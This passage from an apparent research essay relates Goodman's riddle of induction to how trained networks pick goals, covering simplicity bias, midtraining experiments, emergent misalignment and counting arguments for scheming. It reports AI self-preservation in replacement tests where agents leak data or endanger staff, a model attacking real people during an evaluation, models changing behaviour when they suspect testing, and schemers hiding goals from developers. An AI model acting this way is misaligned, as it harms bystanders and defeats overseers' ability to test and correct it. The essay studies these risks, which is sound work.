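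Some evidence supports this. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text. They gave the image networks pictures and the text networks the matching captions, then checked whether items that were close neighbors in one network were also close in the other. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors agreed with those of the vision models. They proposed that networks are converging on a common model of reality. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open whether this reflects strong agreement with noise or poor agreement.

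Later tests have had mixed results. Rishi Jha and colleagues showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) that a program can translate one text model's internal codes into another's without any matched examples, which would be hard to explain if the two had nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, found that common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even without real agreement. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, though networks still tended to agree on which items are close neighbors.

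The best-known evidence against shared concepts comes from adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to mislead a network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) describes a case in which a change too slight for people to see made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found that networks use features that people can't recognize but that are useful for prediction. This cast doubt on researchers' initial assumption that such networks had memorized meaningless noise. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new images well. When the team instead removed the features that people can't recognize from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

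Buckner sees this as a challenge to Quine. Evolution may explain why people project the features they do, but it doesn't show that other features fail to project. A bird with an extra type of color receptor sees real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. A network's feature may likewise be real but imperceptible to us, or it may be an artifact, like a lens flare in a photograph, which reliably indicates a bright light but isn't part of the scene. Buckner thinks nobody can yet say in general which kind a given feature is.

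The mismatch is only partial. When Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images and asked which labels a computer would give them, the people did better than chance. But adversarial images are also a problem for the argument from convergence. An image designed to fool one network often fools others, and they often give it the same wrong label. So networks can share features with one another that they do not share with people, and even strong agreement among networks is not enough evidence that they share our concepts.

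The premise is more plausible for some of the three goals than for others. Trinh and Nguyen found signs that the CoinRun network may have had no concept of a coin at all. A language model is much more likely to have a concept of honesty, because people have written so much about lying. In what it calls rough research notes, Forethought guesses that a value common in such text may be easy to teach, since the model only has to learn a pointer to a concept it already has. Later sections cover experiments on which concepts a model extends and methods for finding concepts in its internals.

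Approval may be the most fragile of the three. A model could learn to predict users' approval partly from cues that no user notices, such as turns of phrase, and be right nearly every time. But a system that *pursues* approval searches for whatever scores highest on its own concept of approval. Like the search that produces adversarial images, this could lead to outputs that contain the cues but that the user would not approve of on reflection. A concept that works well for prediction may therefore be unsuitable as a goal.

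### Rivals that are just as natural

Even a natural goal and a perfect match of concepts would leave the natural proxies. Each of the three goals has at least one:

| Intended goal | Natural proxy | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Go right | The coin is somewhere else |
| Be honest | Say what the rater believes | The rater is wrong |
| Do what the user would approve of | Get the user to express approval | The user has missed something |

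A rater here is a person who scores a model's answers in training. In the first row, a direction is at least as natural as a coin. In the second, honesty means asserting only what you believe, and the proxy means asserting only what the rater believes. The two differ only in whose beliefs count, so it is hard to see how any account of naturalness could rank one far above the other. In the last row, the proxy is probably more natural, since an expression of approval is an actual event and what someone would approve of is hypothetical.

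"Get reward" is a rival to all three, and it does well on the tests that philosophers designed to exclude grue. Lewis wanted natural properties to be relevant to causes. In training, reward changes the network's settings, and honesty changes them only by affecting the reward. Gärdenfors wanted natural concepts to be convex regions, and "a reward of at least 9" is convex. Scorzato wanted quantities that people can measure directly. The training program records the reward as a number, but no instrument measures honesty directly.

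Rating errors make the problem worse because they can reward a proxy for honesty more than honesty itself. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in training and the rater is mistaken about 20 of them. A model that always says what it knows to be true gets 980 good marks, while one that says what the rater believes gets all 1,000. Forethought expects honesty to be among the values that training is most likely to lose for this reason, especially on topics where raters hold strong and incorrect opinions, or where a model can get higher marks by exaggerating the quality of its work.

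One reply is that a system can't aim at reward until it has learned that it is in training, and by then it may already have acquired a simpler goal. This is plausible for "get reward", and the CoinRun network presumably never learned that it was in training. The reply is weaker for "say what the rater believes", which requires only some understanding of people, and a language model gets that from its training text. Anyone who makes this reply is also relying on the order in which a system learns things, and has given up the claim that the intended goal is more natural.

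If learning algorithms do avoid gerrymandered goals, naturalness can still complement testing, as simplicity did, because developers then have only a few natural candidates to tell apart. This is easy in the coin example. To tell honesty from agreement with the rater, developers need questions that the rater gets wrong and the developers get right. They can arrange some of these cases, for example by recruiting raters with a known misconception. But when the developers share the rater's mistake, they will mark the honest answer as wrong.

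## Which goals learning algorithms prefer in practice

When two rules fit the training data equally well, developers can retrain a network under slightly different conditions, as often as they can afford, and see which rule it follows each time. Nobody can form emeralds again in this way to see whether they come out grue. Arguments from simplicity and natural kinds had to assume which rule a learner would prefer, but experiments can measure some of these preferences.

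The basic design has four steps:

1. Choose two rules that give the same answer on every training example.
2. Train a network on those examples, and repeat the training from several random starting points.
3. Test the trained networks on cases where the rules give different answers, and count how often they follow each rule.
4. Change one thing, such as the network's architecture or the documents it learned from earlier, and do it all again.

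CoinRun went through the first three steps. The fourth helps to show where a preference comes from.

Such an experiment can rank only rules that give different results on its test cases, so developers learn more from it about natural proxies than about switching goals. But a general preference for simple rules would also count against most switching goals, and researchers have looked for such a preference.

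### The bias toward simple rules

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied a small network that takes seven bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a rule is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They gave the untrained network's parameters random values 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. They estimated the complexity *K* of each rule with a compression method that gives short descriptions to lists with repeated patterns. The probability of a rule fell roughly as 2^(−*K*), which is the simplicity prior that theorists assume.

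How fast the probability falls matters because complex rules are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of rules and halves the probability of each. These effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to implement a rule of any given complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9*K*), the rules of complexity 100 would together be 512 times as probable as those of complexity 10, and the network would nearly always implement a complicated one.

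In one type of network, Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the starting settings from a wider range. Even then, the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, which left about 2 × 10¹⁹ rules that fit the training data perfectly. Picking one of these rules at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The full-bias network made significantly fewer errors than the weakened-bias network when the correct rule was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The rule that the full-bias network found most often was typically simpler than the correct one.

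Training seems to have added little to this preference. The rules that trained networks learned closely matched a calculation from Bayes' rule that used only the training data and the prior from random settings. Networks that classified small images of digits and objects showed a similar pattern, though they were too large for the full calculation. Other biases from the training algorithm probably affect large language models a good deal, as Mingard and colleagues acknowledge.

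This bias is only of limited help against grue. The test inputs were the half left out of training, whereas a grue-like rule depends on a condition that never varies in training. Suppose every training input has 0 as its second bit, and the intended rule is to copy the first bit. A rival rule copies the first bit when the second is 0 and reverses it when the second is 1. If we list each rule's outputs in input order, the intended rule gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and the rival gives 32 zeros, 64 ones and 32 more zeros. Both lists compress extremely well, so a preference for simple rules probably favors the intended one, but perhaps by only a few bits.

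### When the simplest cue is the wrong one

An earlier paper, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), showed that the same preference can be harmful. It gives the example of a program that tells photos of white swans from photos of bears. The program can go by color, which is easy to compute but fails on polar bears, or by shape, which is harder to compute but almost never fails. The paper's experiments were set up in a similar way, with an easy cue and a hard one that both predicted the right answer.

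In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photo, and a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. After training four standard image networks, the researchers randomly shuffled either the digits or the photos across the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photos had no effect, so the networks had ignored the cars and trucks. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when the photos were its only cue, so it was able to learn the harder cue.

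On artificial data, networks followed one simple cue and ignored 249 complex ones. They also followed a simple cue when it was less reliable than the complex ones. That cue carried no information in 10% of the examples, so relying on it alone would give 95% accuracy, while each complex cue was always right. The networks scored about 95% on new data but between 98% and nearly 100% on the training data, presumably because they had memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning a better cue. If developers add cases that separate the intended goal from a proxy, a network may likewise memorize those cases as exceptions and keep using the proxy for everything else. Two standard remedies, combining several networks and training on adversarial examples, did not solve the problem.

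Shah, Tamuly and colleagues needed a definition of simplicity before they could test for it, so they counted the straight pieces in the boundary that a cue needs to separate the two classes. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out that demonstrations like the one with digits and photos used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one for networks with a single hidden layer. Goodman would probably have expected this difficulty, because what counts as one feature depends on the vocabulary used to describe it.

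The bias that helps a network find a simple correct rule can therefore also lead it to a simple wrong one. For hard problems, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends the opposite of Occam's razor. It argues that the problems that interest machine learning researchers took nature millions of years to solve and have puzzled engineers for decades, so a very simple rule that seems to solve one is probably a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Developers can look for shortcuts by training a small network first. If it does well on a dataset that should be difficult, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. By the same reasoning, developers should worry if a tiny model quickly learns to look perfectly honest.

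### The cheese experiment

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of the behavior they want. Fine-tuning starts from the settings that pretraining produced rather than from random ones, so those settings are part of its inductive bias. Researchers can deliberately change them through midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns from more documents.

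Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used this stage to control how a model generalizes. They suspected that fine-tuning often fails in new situations because examples of good behavior don't specify which generalization the developers intend. Suppose developers want a model to value things that are affordable and easy to get, but they have only chat transcripts in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The transcripts fit the intended value, but they also fit a preference for American things, or a taste in cheese that doesn't extend to anything else.

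The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers wrote two model specs. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by support for America.
2. They generated a large set of documents about each spec and trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, one on each set.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same cheese transcripts.
4. They tested both on subjects that the transcripts did not cover.

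The first model consistently preferred more affordable options in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and general chat data, but not on the cheese transcripts, showed these values less strongly, so both stages of training contributed.

The *Model Spec Midtraining* collection for the pro-America model contains 6,400 invented documents, including product reviews, audit reports, forum threads and a podcast transcript. In one, the assistant reviews an organic Monterey Jack from a family-run creamery in California. In another, an association of cheese importers warns its members about the assistant's opinions. About 1,600 of the documents concern what makes a cheese American, and 1,400 set out the nationalist philosophy behind the preference.

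"Affordable" and "American" are both ordinary, well-entrenched words, so the usual objections to "grue" give no reason to prefer one over the other. The earlier documents determined which value each model learned, but they also attributed the cheese preferences to one of the two values, so each model was in effect given the answer before the examples. The experiment shows that such documents can determine which of two natural values a model learns when the fine-tuning examples fit both. It doesn't show which value a model would have learned from the cheese transcripts alone.

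### The replacement test

The second experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* addressed a more serious problem, which researchers call agentic misalignment. In the tests, a model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company information or endangering an employee. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a spec that discourages such harm, explains how fear of termination can distort judgment, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They midtrained two models on the spec, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations with a single question and answer.

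As a baseline they used fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning. This is how often the models took harmful actions, averaged over the tests:

| Model | Originally | Baseline | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The drop was large and carried over from short conversations to long tasks with tools, where the model had to discover the threat itself. The conversations fit both "accept replacement" and "talk calmly about replacement when a user brings it up". The models generalized in the first way much more often after midtraining, though midtraining alone fell far short of the same result.

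The advantage depends on the amount of fine-tuning. The researchers kept midtraining at 41 million tokens (words or parts of words) and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Baseline models needed roughly 10 to 60 times as much fine-tuning data to do as well as midtrained models. But at 80,000 examples, the Qwen3-32B baseline caught up, and both methods came close to zero. The test was then too easy to show a difference between them. Midtraining may mainly save data, or it may still help in harder situations that nobody has tested.

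Another comparison used two equally long specs based on the same five rules. One explained the reasons for each rule, and the other split each rule into many subrules. Models trained on the five rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, explanations cut the rate of such reinterpretation from 20% to 2%, and subrules cut it to 12%. In Qwen3-32B, explanations cut it from 6% to 0%, and subrules cut it to 2%. A list of rules, like a list of observed green emeralds, is consistent with many generalizations. Explaining the rules excludes some of these generalizations, and on this evidence it excludes more than an equally long set of subrules does.

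The two experiments differ in when the models were trained on the documents, which may matter. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, the team explained that the cheese models got their documents before any chat training, when they had not yet learned that they were Llama. The models in the replacement test had already been through chat training, because the team wanted to know whether the method would help finished products. A commenter had worried that a model with some idea of what it is might learn from the documents that its developers want it to display certain traits, and play along, instead of learning that it has those traits. Either lesson would lower the rates in the table.

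### Where midtraining made little difference

Other kinds of midtraining have had weaker effects. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved systems reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened this effect but didn't remove it.

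In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to scale this up. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One version learned from 230,000 documents, mostly fictional scenarios, in which AI systems choose the aligned action. Another learned from the same number of documents in which they choose the misaligned action, and the third learned from neither set. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden differences between them.

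On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The two midtrained versions scored about the same on five of seven kinds of chat test, and each did better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the version with no midtraining, so even stories about misbehaving machines did no harm and sometimes seemed to help. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making alignment more prominent, whether the machines in them behaved well or badly. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

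This largely negative result doesn't contradict the cheese experiment. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained their models on documents, then on examples of the behavior the documents explained, and the documents affected what the models learned from those examples. OpenAI followed its documents with math and coding problems, where honesty and concern for people make little difference to the right answer, so the later training made little use of the concepts in the documents. This explanation is plausible but untested. The two projects also used different models and documents with different content, and OpenAI lists documents about a model's spec among the alternatives worth trying.

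*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining (2026)* includes a result that is harder to reconcile with the cheese experiment. It concerns two rules, labeled "Charter" and "coin" (the second has nothing to do with CoinRun). The researchers gave copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, a million tokens of documents that favored one rule or the other, then fine-tuned them on cases where the rules agree. When the rules conflicted, this is what the models did:

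| Midtraining documents | Followed Charter | Followed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Favored Charter | 11% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 79% |
| Favored coin | 11% | 82% |

The documents made no visible difference to the models' strong preference for "coin". When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favored Charter, Charter's share stayed at 11% or 12%, while fine-tuning entirely on Charter examples raised it to about 95%. The model may have been too weak to benefit, since at least 70% of its answers were unusable before fine-tuning. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Even so, the result shows that a fine-tuning set can bring out a strong preference between two rules that it does not distinguish, and that documents don't always change that preference.

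The effects of documents can also wear off. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to be compassionate toward animals. After training on about 3,000 documents, the model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. It also became more compassionate toward people, whom the documents did not mention. But after another 5,000 examples of ordinary chat training, its advantage over the other model was gone. The documents also contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, so the initial gap may be due as much to the amount of text as to its form.

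A team at Google DeepMind applied the method from *Model Spec Midtraining* to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. They tested the model in four situations unlike its training. One was the replacement test, and in another the model played a therapist while another program played a client with escalating delusions. Chat fine-tuning helped in all four situations, and midtraining helped in most, often adding to the effect of fine-tuning. Before getting these results, the team spent many weeks without a positive one, and early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities.

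No theory predicted which of these projects would work. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases (2026)* states more generally that choosing a training method or architecture for a given dataset "largely relies on trial and error".

### Narrow examples and broad lessons

The Gemini team also encountered a natural proxy by accident. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples of it doing so. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but every request in that part of the data was unclear, so "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask" fit it equally well, and the model learned the simpler rule. No single example would have revealed the problem, so the team had a language model look for recurring patterns across batches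 of examples and count how often each occurred.

A more alarming example of the same pattern is **emergent misalignment**, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Turner and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, a study by Soligo and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to produce than the narrow kind, even though the training examples never go beyond a narrow lesson such as "give bad medical advice". Broad misalignment also seems hard to avoid by changing the size of the training steps. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 step-size schedules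 on one model and one subject, and none produced better broad alignment while fitting the harmful examples equally well.

Broad generalization need not involve anything harmful. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete names of American birds from an 1838 book by the naturalist John James Audubon, and the model took on a general nineteenth-century persona. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and mentions that the effect was much weaker in models whose weights are public. The paper's own results show that what a model learns from a training example can depend on the other data in the training set.

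One explanation of such results is that the model has acquired a persona, such as that of an evil assistant or a Victorian naturalist. On this view, pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning selects the one most likely to have written the examples. The persona would then be a natural kind for the model, and learning a whole persona would be simpler than learning to behave differently only on medical questions.

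Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this explanation for emergent misalignment. They recorded the internal activity of models before the harmful fine-tuning, on the fine-tuning prompts and on 822 test prompts from real chatbot conversations. The closer a test prompt's activity was to the average for the fine-tuning prompts, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved on that prompt. The average correlation across twelve combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, where −1 would mean distance perfectly predicted how the prompts ranked by bad behavior. When the researchers instead told a model to act evil, distance made no difference. A full change of persona would presumably also affect behavior regardless of distance.

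Changing the format of the fine-tuning data without changing its content also reduced its effect, by 52.5% on average. One conversion turned a question about musical taste, answered with "out-of-tune recorder solos", into a request for a function, answered with one that returned the same words. The researchers then compared the internal changes that go with misalignment in models trained on different data. In one model, the changes from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). These models don't seem to share a single concept of being bad that any harmful example activates.

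These findings fit Quine's account of induction well. He held that learners extend what they learn to things they already find similar, and here the researchers measured a model's sense of similarity before fine-tuning. The models still generalize broadly, even to subjects absent from the fine-tuning, but less strongly as those subjects become less similar to the training data. Their sense of similarity also differs from ours. A person would probably consider bad advice equally bad whether it came in conversation or in computer code, but the models treated the two quite differently. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because another model graded the answers, and its grades correlated only moderately with human ones (0.6).

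This preference for breadth helps developers who want a broad goal, such as honesty everywhere, but can only show it in a few settings. It also makes goals with exceptions harder to teach, unless the training data includes plenty of cases where each exception applies and plenty where it doesn't.

### Entrenchment acquired from text

Goodman proposed that people project the predicates with the best record in past predictions. A language model builds up its own record in pretraining, where it makes an enormous number of predictions about the next word and the algorithm strengthens whatever helped it predict correctly. "Green" and "honest" help to predict a great deal of text, while "grue" helps almost only in philosophy papers. A pretrained model therefore starts fine-tuning with something very like entrenchment, acquired from the people who wrote the text.

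The cheese experiment shows that this kind of entrenchment can determine which predicate a model projects, as Goodman said it does in people. It also shows how easily someone can produce entrenchment. Li, Wichers and colleagues used 6,400 invented documents to make patriotism projectible from a liking for cheese, whereas "green" became entrenched over centuries of use by English speakers.

But mentioning a predicate often is not enough to entrench it. Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could list the traits in their documents when asked about their values, but did not reliably show those traits in conversation. Training OpenAI's model on about 340 million tokens of stories had little effect on how it later acted. Goodman measured entrenchment by the predictions people had actually made with a predicate, and a similar distinction between mention and use may apply to models. A model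 can learn about a value from documents, but the value seems to affect its behavior mostly when later fine-tuning gives it occasions to use that value. This kind of entrenchment can also be shallower than that of a word like "green" in human speakers. The animal-welfare model lost its advantage after a few thousand conversations about something else.

A model's habits of projection partly cause what it does in new situations, so anyone predicting its behavior has good reason to study them, although habits measured in one system may not carry over to another. The standard objection to Goodman was that entrenchment describes speakers' habits and has no bearing on the color of the next emerald. That objection is much weaker when the thing being predicted is the learner itself.

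Entrenchment still doesn't favor the intended goal itself, since flattery is as familiar from text as honesty is. Forethought suggests that training may favor values that both come up in many circumstances early on and can be expressed in terms of what the model observes directly. One example is the value that a certain type of text is good. Such a value could easily be a proxy for the intended goal.

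Training text can even entrench a switching goal. "Serve people until 2040 and then turn on them" is as contrived as "grue", but "serve people until you are powerful enough to turn on them" is the plot of many stories in a language model's training data. The second goal still has two parts, but it may be a single familiar idea to a model trained on those stories. OpenAI's result is mildly reassuring, since training its model on a large number of additional stories like these had no lasting effect on how it behaved as an agent.

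## Counting arguments and hidden motives

A schemer can behave exactly like a system with a switching goal, well up to some point and badly after it, but the schemer's goal stays the same throughout. Suppose a nephew visits his rich aunt every Sunday until the third of May, when she signs a will leaving him her house, and then never visits again. His desire for the house explains both why he visited and why he stopped, so nobody would explain his behavior by a rule as contrived as "grue", such as "visit until the third of May and stay away afterwards".

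Suppose a model's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the distant future, the stock example of an arbitrary goal. It answers honestly in training because its developers would retrain it if it lied, and retraining might change its goal. Once they can't retrain it, honesty no longer serves that goal. The usual objections to "grue" don't apply, because the goal mentions no date and has no second part that takes effect later. A schemer also needs only one goal, whereas a switching goal consists of two goals and a condition for switching between them. The schemer can work out when to be honest from what it knows about its developers.

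The color of an emerald in Goodman's riddle doesn't depend on whether anyone has examined it, but a model can represent the fact that its developers are examining it and can act on that fact.

### Models that suspect a test

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

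A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic tried to measure the effect of this suspicion by examining models' internal activity during behavioral audits. Awareness of a test appeared to influence a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

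Two experiments address this more directly. In the first, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line at the start identifying it as part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

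*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), the other experiment, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did *worse* in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from a schemer. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. The line that peralice added also gave a hint of what the benchmark measured, so the two experiments' results may be compatible. Both fit a model that tries to do whatever testers are looking for, but also a helpful model trying to understand an odd assignment.

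A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A schemer that believed it was in a test would have behaved well, so this looks like some other failure.

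Newer models behaved better in the evaluation, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training could be the reason, or the newer models may have recognized that they were being evaluated. Their good behavior fits both explanations.

### Two counting arguments

The best-known reasons for expecting schemers come from *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. The **strict counting argument** runs as follows:

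1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that concerns what happens after the current training episode, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to get high reward now.
3. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

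The **hazy counting argument** has a weaker conclusion. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid all of them.

Arvan's argument counted every function that fits the data, but neither of these arguments does. Carlsmith counts goals that would each give a capable model a reason to behave well in training, so his argument doesn't rely on sudden changes at midnight for no reason. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that are trained with ordinary methods and sophisticated enough to scheme.

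### The parallel argument about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that trained networks overfit, meaning that they do well on their training data but badly on new data of the same sort. To do well on new data, a network has to learn a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do almost anything outside the training data. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one, other things equal.

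They work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems (10,000 × 10,000) and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from problems to sums. Fixing the answers to the 992 training problems still leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions, a number with about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular new problem right, yet real networks learn to add. The argument also implies that wider networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions and most of those are bad, but wider networks usually generalize better.

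Networks can overfit. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new cases. In the space of possible settings, these networks lay close to a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new cases right. Normal training could have ended at one of the bad networks, but something in the process led to a good one instead.

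The parallel seems to refute the strict argument as stated. We can't infer which sort of network training will produce just from the fact that one sort is more numerous.

Carlsmith replied, in comments on a draft of the essay, that he finds the hazy argument the more compelling of the two, though he admits that it is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope think it fails for the same reason, since there are also many ways to overfit and networks mostly don't. They offer, at least in outline, the explanation that Carlsmith asks for. They argue that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize as people want, because otherwise it would have no commercial value.

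That evidence is weaker for schemers than for overfitting. The held-out addition problems resembled the training problems, and a schemer would get those right too, because it wants to look good. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, in which performance in training predicted performance on test data that looked fairly different. But those systems had no motive to act differently once the test was over. People learned that networks rarely overfit by checking them on new data, and a schemer is by definition a system that would pass that check. The hazy argument therefore survives better than the strict one, though it supports only taking the possibility of scheming seriously.

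### Dividing up the possibilities

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the **principle of indifference**, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. It works for the faces of a die because manufacturers make dice to land on each face equally often. If we apply it instead to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we should expect dice to often stand on their corners.

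The result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. With some invented numbers, here is the principle applied to a trained model:

| Possibilities, each with an equal share | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| The model is a schemer, or it isn't | 0.5 |
| It has the intended goal, wants reward, has a mixture of habits, or is a schemer | 0.25 |
| It has one of 1,000 final goals, 999 of which would lead it to scheme | 0.999 |

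The model is the same in every row. This is Goodman's problem again, because what counts as *one* possibility depends on the vocabulary, just as what counts as one color does.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed restricting the principle to the facts that explain the others, which might rescue it. If a model's goal explains its behavior, then we may assign equal probabilities to the possible goals but not to the possible behaviors. That would allow the argument about schemers and block the one about addition. Belrose and Pope don't accept this restriction, partly because they regard goals as only patterns in behavior. Anyone who does accept it still needs a way to decide when two goals count as different, since "make paperclips" could be one goal or a million goals that differ in the size of the paperclip.

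### Counting networks instead of functions

Some defenders of the strict argument say that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. Evan Hubinger's version counts the ways to set a network's parameters, many of which can produce the same function. Suppose a tiny network has twenty parameters, each 0 or 1. If a rule requires particular values for ten of them, the other ten are free, so 1,024 networks follow the rule. If a more complicated rule requires fifteen, only 32 networks follow it. Counting networks therefore gives the simplicity prior, in which a rule's weight halves with every extra bit it requires.

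If we count this way, we should expect networks to learn to add. A network that adds correctly on only the 992 training problems and answers 0 to everything else needs settings that distinguish those problems from the other 99,999,008. If the training problems were selected at random, this takes about 18,000 bits, far more than a general procedure for addition needs.

But then it is unclear what the counting contributes. A critic in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but a guess of about 0.6 is still very likely to be close. The number of possibilities matters only once each has a weight, and depending on the weights, the argument can go either way. Suppose the intended goal takes 10 bits and 1,000 goals would lead to scheming. If each of those takes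 15 bits, together they outweigh the intended goal by about 31 to 1. If each takes 25 bits, the intended goal outweighs them together by about 33 to 1.

The same critic thinks CoinRun should make people less pessimistic. Astronomically many strange rules fit a training set in which 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, but the network learned to go for the coin. A defender replies that a CoinRun network can't scheme, and that for a system that can, every long-term goal fits *every* training set, because giving the right answers is the best way to serve the goal. Adding cases that distinguish "coin" from "wall" therefore doesn't help distinguish "coin" from "paperclips, so get the coin for now". The defender concedes that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if scheming is not really an option for the system.

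That seems to be the main point of disagreement. The critic is reasoning from systems that researchers have trained and tested, while the defender is reasoning from systems that plan so well that the comparison no longer holds.

### Whether schemers have simpler goals

A related argument is that training may favor schemers because their goals can be simpler. Almost any long-term goal would lead a capable model to behave well in training, so a schemer's goal could be very simple. A model that values good behavior for its own sake needs the particular goal its developers had in mind, which is probably more complicated.

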